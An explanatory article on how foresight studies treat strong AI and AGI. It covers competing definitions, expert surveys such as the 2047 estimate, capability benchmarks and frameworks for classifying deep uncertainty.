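# Strong artificial intelligence in foresight studies: how a contested prospect is analysed under deep uncertainty

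## What do strong AI, foresight and deep uncertainty mean?

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, usually means a machine whose general intelligence matches or exceeds a human's. Researchers disagree about when such a machine will exist, how to build it and how it would change the societies that build it. Some doubt that present methods can produce one. Futures studies, whose practice is called foresight, grew up after the Second World War to help governments and companies think about prospects like this, which matter a great deal and for which past statistics offer little guidance. Analysts who study long-term policy decisions, a neighbouring field, use the term deep uncertainty for situations where the people involved cannot settle how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or which outcomes they want.

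### Two meanings of strong AI

The phrase "strong AI" began as the name of a philosophical thesis. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) contrasted it with a more modest view he called weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind precisely. Strong AI holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them too.

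Searle thought the strong view was false, and his argument against it, the Chinese room, became one of the best-known thought experiments in philosophy. He aimed it at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, a program of this type can answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that is not stated in the story. To examine whether such a program understands the story, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does and still understands no Chinese, so Searle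 concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

One common reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than Searle made it sound, because part of a person might have a capacity that the person cannot report. Searle considered this possibility too, and insisted that the part handling Chinese would know only which squiggle follows which. His opponents deny this, so the exchange settles little. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he argued that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers as well as run the right program.

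The Chinese room's answers are perfect by construction, and this is the feature that matters for studying the future. If Searle is right, no observation of what a machine can do will establish that strong AI in his sense has arrived, so a forecaster who named a date for it could not find out whether the date was correct.

Engineers, forecasters and policy analysts later borrowed the phrase but dropped its reference to a mind. They use strong AI to mean general capability, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a typical definition, counting as AGI any system that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of fields, at least as well as people do. This definition doesn't require understanding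 or consciousness. Other definitions set different thresholds, sometimes very different ones. Superintelligence usually refers to what may lie beyond all these thresholds, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

Unlike the chatbots of 2023, the leading models of December 2026 work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, according to an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Sarma and colleagues cite.

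### Forecasting and foresight

Prediction, forecasting and foresight are near-synonyms in everyday speech. In *Analysis of Uncertainties and Levels of Foreknowledge*, Magruk (2021) gives dictionary-style definitions that distinguish them. He defines a prediction as a statement of what someone thinks will happen, forecasting as judging what is likely to happen from the information available now, and foresight as the ability to judge correctly what is going to happen and to plan one's actions accordingly.

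Practitioners of foresight tend to emphasise planning and to expect much less accuracy in prediction. *Strategic Foresight* (Kohler, 2021), a review of methods written at ETH Zürich for the Swiss civil protection authorities, adopts an older definition by Coates. He defines foresight as any means, numerical or otherwise, of monitoring the signs of developing trends, and considers it most useful when analysts connect it directly to policy. It does not itself decide policy; Coates called it "merely a step in planning". Kohler also lists forecasting among the methods of foresight, alongside scenarios, simulation and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). Foresight is therefore a wider practice that may use forecasts, which state what is likely or when, but can continue when nobody has a good one.

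"There is an even chance of strong AI by 2047" is a forecast. A ministry is doing foresight when it asks which of its present plans would fail if strong AI came in 2030, and which would fail if it never came. It can do this without deciding which outcome to expect. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials argue less about when AGI will arrive and more about how to prepare for a range of futures.

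In practice people blur the line, partly because of the field's history, much of which began with the Cold War. The US Air Force founded RAND in 1948 to help plan strategy against the Soviet Union. In the 1950s researchers there developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions anonymously, reads the other answers and revises its own over several rounds until opinion converges. Another RAND analyst, Herman Kahn, wrote imaginary accounts by people living in the future. He called them scenarios, a word he reportedly picked up when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it in favour of "screenplay". *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), also a RAND study, recounts this story and describes how badly the early panels did. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a Delphi panel's expectations for 1984, 2000 and beyond. Lempert and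 colleagues examined eight of the projections for 2000 and found that seven had not come about as the panel had conceived them. The panel had expected mining on the Moon, regional control of the weather and "high IQ" robotic machines. Futurists were therefore predicting capable machines almost from the start, although they got the date wrong.

A second tradition had little to do with the military. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim proposed a critical and humanistic "futurology". In the early 1970s, concern about the environment drew wide public interest to the subject, above all through *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists. Its team used the computer model World3 to argue that economic growth would outrun the Earth's resources within a century. Researchers in this tradition began to speak of "futures"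 in the plural, a sign that they had stopped looking for the single one that would occur.

Companies also began to consider more than one future. Planners at the oil company Shell wrote small sets of contrasting scenarios and asked managers to think through each. According to the best-known success story, Shell reacted more nimbly to the collapse of oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already worked through such a case. Lempert and colleagues repeat this story from Peter Schwartz, a leading advocate of scenario planning, and a single favourable anecdote from such a source is thin evidence. Kohler concedes that it is still difficult to assess systematically how well scenario planning works.

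Governments, meanwhile, wanted to know which technologies to back. Japan has run large Delphi surveys on science and technology every five years since 1970, with thousands of participants. European governments took up technology foresight in the 1990s, partly because they believed that a country's economic success depends on how fast it adopts new technologies. Organisers in Britain and elsewhere valued the conversations between officials, scientists and business leaders at least as much as the resulting documents. Yet Lempert and colleagues observe that many participants tacitly assumed the purpose was to reduce uncertainty, and that organisers who had to give policy advice usually relied on one forecast or a handful. They had no method for making recommendations while keeping many futures in view.

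### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight complained that people used the word "risk" for two different things, and he proposed to separate them. He kept "risk" for cases where one knows how the outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either from calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with house fires. Nobody can say whether a particular house will burn this year, but an insurer with thousands of houses knows roughly how many will, so owners can pay a regular premium instead of facing a possible catastrophic loss. Knight argued that risk of this kind is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

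He reserved "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, generally because the situation is close to unique. His usual example is a business decision. A manufacturer who expands a factory has to guess what customers will want when the goods are ready, which the customers themselves do not yet know. There are no records of many identical factories in identical markets from which to calculate the odds, so no insurer will cover the possible loss, and the manufacturer acts on judgment.

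Knight added qualifications that matter for AI but that later summaries often leave out. He noted that a person facing a unique decision will usually express a hunch as odds and treat it like any other probability. Quoting percentages for strong AI therefore does not make it a risk in his sense. He also thought that one might, within narrow limits, group a single person's judgments and see how reliable they are, even when the events judged are unrelated. Modern forecasting tournaments rest on much the same idea. This cannot be done for AGI forecasts because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

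Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. Deep uncertainty covers more. In the definition that Lempert and colleagues gave, and that has become standard, it exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the model, meaning the account of how the main driving forces act on one another;
- the probabilities that belong to the model's key variables and parameters;
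- the values by which to rank the possible outcomes.

Why these three? They are the inputs to the ordinary method of deciding under uncertainty, which scores each available action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*o*(*a*, *s*)), summed over every possible state of the world *s*.

Here *o*(*a*, *s*) is the outcome the model gives for action *a* in state *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of that state, and *u* is the value of the outcome. One then picks the action with the highest score. People who disagree about *o*, *p* or *u* will compute different scores from the same facts, even if none of them makes a mistake.

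The dispute over World3 was about *o*. Economists objected that the model had no prices, so scarcity never led anyone to use less of a resource or find a substitute. Other critics thought its assumptions about technical progress were far too pessimistic. Changing those assumptions changed the conclusion, and nobody had data from the coming century to settle who was right. Climate policy is the standard example for *p*. Lempert and colleagues doubt that experts can give well-founded odds on, say, a new technology making emission cuts much cheaper, and they expect each interested party to favour whichever odds support the policy it already wants. Two governments could also disagree about *u*. Even if they shared a climate model and every probability in it, they could rank the outcomes differently because one cares more about growth and the other about intact ecosystems.

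The definition applies when people either "do not know" or "cannot agree", so a group of individually confident experts who contradict one another is deeply uncertain as a group. Because the parts of the definition are joined by "and/or", a dispute about values alone is strictly enough, which would include many ordinary political arguments. Usage also varies, and on some of the graded scales that analysts have since built, the term refers only to the top level.

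Strong AI seems to satisfy all three parts, which is more than the definition requires. Specialists disagree about the model, specifically whether enlarging present systems can lead to AGI or whether a new design is needed. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Estimates of the probabilities also varied when they wrote in early 2026. Some heads of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, prediction markets centred on the 2030s, and the latest large survey of researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Values can differ too, since a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may, they note, still weigh security against innovation differently. They describe the whole situation as one of deep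 uncertainty, but their own study contains some grounds for doubting this. Part of the spread in dates arises because forecasters use one name for different things, and that part would disappear if they agreed on a definition. Sarma and colleagues also hold that trends in computing power and investment are useful for prediction, at least in the near term. If so, some questions about strong AI may be like Knight's house fires, or at least closer to them than the word "deep" suggests.

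## Can foresight study something that has no agreed definition?

Foresight can study strong AI without an agreed definition if each forecast or scenario specifies the event it is about, but many do not. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of the AGI era. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, nobody can say what evidence would show them to be wrong. Other people do define AGI, but their definitions describe events that could happen decades apart.

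### What would count as success

The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, is economic: a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, separates this into three conditions: the system has to cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on its own. Sarma and colleagues call their definition similar, but it is easier to meet because it requires only performance at or above the human level and leaves out autonomy. Both definitions leave open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Someone who counts only work done at a computer will conclude that AGI has arrived sooner than someone who also counts nursing and plumbing.

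OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a cruder economic test, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that a narrow technology can also earn billions, as the iPhone did. They instead define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results, and adapt its tests for machines. They score ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

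GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which one can test by asking a system what it discussed with somebody the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill and specialised professional know-how, so a machine could reach 100% and still be unable to do many jobs. They also do not state whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it, a gap identified in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI.

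Initiative of that kind matters more to Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who grade systems by how they perform relative to people and by how autonomous they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, explains that they measure autonomy by the role a system plays towards its user and expect it to increase with capability. Another scale in the compendium, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, runs from a system that can carry out a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. Feng and colleagues dispute the link between autonomy and capability, arguing that designers can choose how autonomous to make a system at any level of capability. If they are right, a very capable system might act only on instructions for years, and a forecast of its abilities would be little help in predicting when people will let it act alone.

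Some analysts care most about whether AI can do AI research. Their threshold is a system that can run the whole cycle of AI research and development without people and so produce markedly better systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Recursive AI" and separate it from AGI, since it could come before or after. This ability matters to analysts because each improved system could help build the next, so AI might advance very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stricter precautions once AI can do AI research autonomously.

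Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers used more measurable definitions, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. No laboratory test can establish that a system is transformative, and a system that its owners never deployed would not qualify, however capable it was.

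Searle's sense of strong AI, a machine that has a mind, differs in kind from the others because, if his Chinese room argument is right, no test of behaviour can settle whether a machine meets it. Researchers would need an accepted theory of which physical processes produce understanding, which they lack, and a way to find out whether a given machine has those processes. A foresight exercise can still address the subject indirectly by examining what would follow if many people came to believe that machines have minds, since polls could measure that belief.

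### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who share a definition may still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The capability stage begins when a system first has the capability, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states become measurable.

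Suppose a computer scientist forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both would be right if a laboratory built the system in 2030 and employers then took fifteen years to reorganise around it. Sarma and colleagues use this example to show that technical and economic forecasters often talk past each other. The electrification of American factories involved a similar delay, with productivity gains across the sector coming two to four decades after the first adoption. That precedent may be a poor guide to AI, because software spreads without new wiring, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help its buyers to install it. But opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a company, so the user figures do not prove that employers will adapt quickly.

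The stages also call for different responses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous as soon as it existed, so security agencies need to watch the earliest stage, which is also the hardest for outsiders to see. Ministries of labour and education can often wait for measurable economic effects. Participants in crisis exercises in 2024 showed that the choice of definition also changes advice in practice.

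### What researchers were forecasting when they said 2047

The date most often quoted for strong AI comes from an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those they could reach. Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents, and 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Grace and colleagues told respondents to disregard tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

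A separate group of 774 people answered a question about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Everyone gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), to each person's three points, representing that person's probability that the milestone will have been reached by year *t*, and then averaged the curves:

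*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Many accounts call it the median, but it is the midpoint of a pooled forecast and can differ from the answer of the middle respondent. The same team had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, which gives three readings:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
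| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the midpoints for HLMI and full automation moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively. The 10% dates also moved earlier, but in 2023 they were still slightly later than in 2016.

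The 69-year gap in the table between 2047 and 2116 is odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. A gap of more than sixty years appears in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason, though they offer several possible explanations. The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about labour did not. Respondents to the labour question had also first considered four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Thinking about actual jobs may have made automation seem more difficult. Some respondents may also have considered how long adoption would take,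 despite the instruction to ignore it.

Forecasts for the HLMI question depended heavily on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities, which should have made no difference. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and their pooled midpoint was 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, and their midpoint was 34 years away. The figure of 2047 therefore blends a forecast of about 2040 with one of about 2057. Agreeing on a definition removes some of the disagreement about strong AI, but these two groups had the same definition and still gave very different forecasts.

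Readers who rely on secondhand accounts of the survey may also get the wrong definition. Sarma and colleagues correctly describe HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task. Elsewhere, even when reporting the 2023 results, they use the wording of an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, which asked only for machines able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". This is a much lower bar, because machines need only match a typical worker in most professions rather than outperform every worker at every task. Anyone who took 2047 as the surveyed researchers' date for the lower bar would probably have a date that is too late. Sarma and colleagues also state that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the survey question expressly excluded. Language models drafted most of their RAND report, while they supplied the outlines, checked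 the text and citations, and revised it. They mention conflated concepts among the errors they corrected in the drafts, but it is impossible to tell how this one arose.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would come after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. About 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Any confusion over what HLMI is also affects these answers. The sample underrepresents researchers in industry, who are closest to the largest systems and were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general. Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster, and they regard the results as one piece of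 evidence among several.

### How the systems of late 2026 measure up

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more direct tests of whether AI meets the economic definitions. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken over 100 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal. The automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

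When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is very fast progress, but the best reported system still automates somewhat less than half of the projects, and the sample covers only part of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that requires dealing with a client, and including either would presumably lower the score. They also left out some work that suits present systems, such as back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page. An automation rate above 50% would therefore not establish that AI can do "most economically valuable work", though it would make the claim much harder to dismiss. HLMI is a stricter standard still,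 since it covers every task and requires the machine to be cheaper as well as better.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the September announcements, has a rate of about 21% in Anthropic's table. Its results elsewhere are extremely uneven. The ARC-AGI-3 test places a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that carried its reasoning over from one request to the next. 吴 considers the lower figure closer to a measure of the model, and the higher one a measure of a complete system built around it. Both results are true, so anyone asking whether AGI has arrived has to decide whether the term applies to the model or the complete system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be wary of the higher figure, because they regard long working memory as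 a workaround that can disguise a lack of long-term memory. 吴 reports that Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on a benchmark that resembles ordinary office processes.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang's announcement had a commercial side. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Critics can also shift their definitions, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, accuses them of moving the threshold towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped to write the well-educated-adult definition but answered Huang with a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which go well beyond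 that definition. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, was more careful than either side, calling Astra important progress towards general ability but saying that it was not claiming the model to be AGI.

There is less evidence on the other definitions. In August 2026 the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% remained their latest total. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself", but this falls far short of AI running the entire research cycle without people. No country's economic statistics show anything like a tenfold acceleration of growth, so AI is not yet transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

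### The objection from uneven abilities

Results like Astra's support a more basic objection, that there is no such event as the arrival of AGI. Researchers call AI's uneven abilities a "jagged frontier", a term from a field experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4. The consultants worked faster and better than colleagues without the model on tasks within its range, but did worse on tasks outside it. If AI keeps developing this way, no single measure will show when AGI has arrived, and any overall score will depend on how someone chose to combine the results for different tasks.

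On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model's total depends heavily on how its abilities are combined. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 28 of the 70 available for everything else. With equal weights, its total is 57%. If the first group counted for 60% of the total instead of 30%, the same model would score 74%. If the score were the geometric mean of the ten abilities, it would be zero, because one of the ten is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and advise people to report the whole profile alongside the total. They note that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness in one ability should pull down the overall score, because in people an extreme deficit usually impairs everything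 else.

Sarma and colleagues answer that the objection fails against a definition that covers all tasks. If AGI means matching human experts at everything, nobody has to weigh one ability against another. Whether people are still better at any task is a matter of fact, and an uneven profile just means that they are. This reply is sound, and it protects HLMI, which covers every task. It doesn't protect definitions that contain the word "most", including OpenAI's and the one Sarma and colleagues adopt, because these need a way of counting tasks before anyone can tell whether a system meets them.

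The reply also has a drawback. Under an all-tasks definition, AGI arrives only when a system can do the last and most difficult task, which may be of little importance. Progress before then is hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. The definition is coherent, but it is probably the wrong thing for a planner to wait for, because most of the effects that governments worry about could happen before it is met.

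For many decisions it is better to name the particular capability that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues define several of these separately, including an AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Either could arrive before AGI. A health ministry concerned about the pathogen can describe what such a system would be able to do, ask experts when they expect it, and prepare for it without defining general intelligence.

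## What kinds of uncertainty do analysts distinguish?

Planners who have defined the event they care about still need to know what kind of uncertainty surrounds it, because research reduces only some kinds. Suppose a town on a tidal river is deciding how high to build a flood wall. Its engineers may not know how high the water will rise because their records are short, because river levels vary by chance from year to year, or because they have no idea what the climate will be like when the wall is old. Longer records would help with the first problem but do little for the others.

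### Where uncertainty enters and where it comes from

In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) proposed a classification that several later ones build on. They define uncertainty as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge, an ideal that nobody reaches, and describe each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. They wrote for analysts who use models to advise policymakers, and they count anything from a computer program to a diagram of boxes and lines as a model.

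Location means the part of the analysis where the uncertainty enters. It may enter with the context, the choice of what to study. If the council asks only how high the wall should be, nobody will examine whether to move the lowest street uphill. It may lie in the model, because hydrologists disagree about how tides and river flow combine or because the software contains an error. The inputs, such as future rainfall and present land use, may be uncertain, and so may the parameters, which are constants that engineers adjust until the model reproduces past floods. These uncertainties accumulate in the model's results. Making the model more elaborate does not always help, because with enough parameters it can match past floods closely and still predict new ones badly if the records contain too little information to fix the parameters' values.

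The nature of an uncertainty is epistemic if it comes from imperfect knowledge, which research may improve. It is ontological if it comes from variation in the thing itself, which Walker and colleagues call variability. In their example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and that uncertainty is ontological. If the coin may be biased, there is also epistemic uncertainty about how often it lands heads. The town faces both kinds. Suppose the river tops four metres in one year out of a hundred on average. The chance that it will do so at least once in fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and further study cannot show which year it will be. But if the engineers have only thirty years of measurements, the true frequency could easily be one year in fifty, which would raise the chance to 64%. Better records would reduce this epistemic uncertainty.

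The line between uncertainty from variability and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is not always clear. Walker and colleagues count technological surprise as a source of variability, along with the randomness of nature, human behaviour and the dynamics of societies. Yet an invention that surprises a ministry may already be familiar to the laboratory that made it, in which case the ministry lacked knowledge. Walker and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell which uncertainties research could reduce, and warn that research can also increase uncertainty by uncovering unsuspected complications.

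### From certainty to total ignorance

The level of an uncertainty is its severity. Walker and colleagues placed three levels between complete determinism and total ignorance: statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance. In *Uncertainty in the framework of policy analysis*, Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2013) later used five numbered levels. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in the *Introduction* to a book on decisions under deep uncertainty, reduced these to four and divided the last into 4a and 4b. The versions differ mainly in their labels.

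Under determinism, the council would know the exact height of every future flood and could build its defences to exactly the right height. Nobody has this knowledge, although analysts sometimes calculate as if they did. *Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture (Doss-Gollin, 2024), gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis that uses a single projection of future sea level.

At the lowest level of uncertainty, engineers choosing the height of a wall still use one forecast but accept that it may be slightly wrong. They change the inputs a little, without trying to measure the error, and stop if the best height stays the same.

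With statistical uncertainty, the engineers can list the outcomes and give them well-founded probabilities, like the 39% above. The council can multiply the damage from each flood by its probability and compare the total with the cost of the wall. This works only if the model is roughly right and the records represent the conditions the wall will face. If either assumption fails, a more severe kind of uncertainty matters more, and refining the percentages is wasted effort. For example, according to Marchau and colleagues, most forecasts of the Channel Tunnel's passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. A confidence interval around those forecasts would not have helped, because the model did not include this competition.

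Sometimes planners can rank outcomes by likelihood without assigning probabilities to them. The engineers might agree that a moderate rise in sea level is more likely than a severe one but be unable to say how much more likely. The 2013 scale treats this kind of uncertainty as a separate level. Kohler's example is a set of trend-based scenarios that differ in their assumptions about economic growth.

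Under scenario uncertainty, planners can list a range of outcomes, but they do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how likely each one is, or even to rank them by likelihood. The council might examine rises of 30 centimetres, 80 centimetres and two metres, and look for a wall that performs acceptably in all three cases. The 2019 version distinguishes cases with a few such futures from cases with many. When planners consider only a few, they are trusting that their range is right, and Marchau and colleagues warn that the consequences may be serious if it is not.

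In a state of recognised ignorance, planners know that they lack even a sound basis for writing scenarios. The engineers might suspect that polar ice could break up in ways that no model represents, but be unable to say how this would affect the river. Further research may resolve some of this ignorance. Walker and colleagues use the term "indeterminacy" for the part that research cannot resolve.

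Total ignorance is not knowing that one does not know. The council cannot name an example of its own total ignorance, because naming it would end the ignorance. Examples are easy to find in hindsight. If a town built its wall before anyone realised that pumping groundwater can make land sink, it was totally ignorant of that danger.

| What the planners can say | 2003 scale | 2013 scale | 2019 scale |
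|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what will happen | Determinism | Complete certainty | Complete certainty |
| One forecast, with small unmeasured errors | No separate level | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Outcomes with probabilities | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Outcomes in order of likelihood | No separate level | Level 3 | No separate level |
| A few outcomes, without probabilities | Scenario uncertainty | Level 4 | Level 3 |
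| Many outcomes, without probabilities | Scenario uncertainty, shading into recognised ignorance | Level 4 | Level 4a |
| Only that they do not know | Recognised ignorance | Level 5 | Level 4b |
| Nothing, because they are unaware of the gap | Total ignorance | Total ignorance | Total ignorance |

The meaning of "deep uncertainty" varies between versions of the scale, as the numbering does. Marchau and colleagues apply the term to both 4a and 4b. Kohler reserves it for level 5 of the 2013 scale, so he excludes cases with many listed futures and no probabilities, which Marchau and colleagues include. He also puts unknown unknowns in level 5, whereas the other versions keep total ignorance separate. Foresight researchers have divided the scale further. *Uncertainties, Knowledge, and Futures in Foresight Studies* (Magruk, 2020), for example, uses eight steps.

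A single project rarely involves only one level of uncertainty. Walker and colleagues recommend a matrix with a row for each location and columns for level and nature, so the town could record statistical uncertainty about rainfall beside recognised ignorance about ice. They had not tried the matrix on a real case when they published it. Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, doubted that it would be practical, because it does not connect the classes of uncertainty to methods for analysing them. They also pointed out that uncertainties interact. An error about tides and an error about rainfall may each be harmless alone but together cause water to overflow the wall, and this is easy to overlook in a table with separate cells.

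They also complained that Walker and colleagues had left out uncertainties that might matter more than any in the model. The 2003 classification deliberately covers only the modeller's view, so it leaves out how the council turns a goal such as "safety" into something measurable, or how it weighs homes against wetlands. The later versions partly fix this by separately grading uncertainty about the outside world, the model, the outcomes and the weights that different people give to those outcomes. The town could then be at level 2 for floods, because it has good probabilities for them, and at level 4 for weights, because its residents want incompatible things.

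### Courtney's levels and Stirling's grid

Business strategists have a similar-looking scale that rests on a different test. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) grades only "residual uncertainty", the uncertainty that remains after the best possible analysis. At its level 1, a forecast is precise enough to point to a single strategy. If the town's engineers expected the highest flood to reach between 3.8 and 4.1 metres, and the council would build the same wall for any height in that range, the problem would be at level 1 even without probabilities. On the 2003 scale, the missing probabilities would make it scenario uncertainty. A severe uncertainty may therefore make no difference to the decision, which the other scales can miss.

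Analysts also distinguish uncertainty over a few distinct outcomes from uncertainty over a continuous range. In late 1995, American long-distance telephone companies were at level 2 because Congress would either deregulate local markets or not. A European company considering whether to sell its products in India was at level 3, because its market research might show only that between 10% and 30% of potential customers would buy, with no natural scenarios in between. Investors in Russia in 1992 were at level 4, "true ambiguity", because they could not even outline the laws that would govern property. Five years later, most industries there had moved to level 3. The level therefore depends on both the decision and its date, and one reason to wait is that the level may fall.

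Courtney and colleagues thought level 4 quite rare and put at least half of all strategy problems at levels 2 and 3. In a later interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty*, Courtney placed most important decisions at levels 3 and 4. The first estimate rests on consulting experience and the second is an interview remark, so neither is good evidence of how common each level is. The scale also does not cover disagreement about aims, because its managers all want a profitable strategy and are unsure only which one will be profitable.

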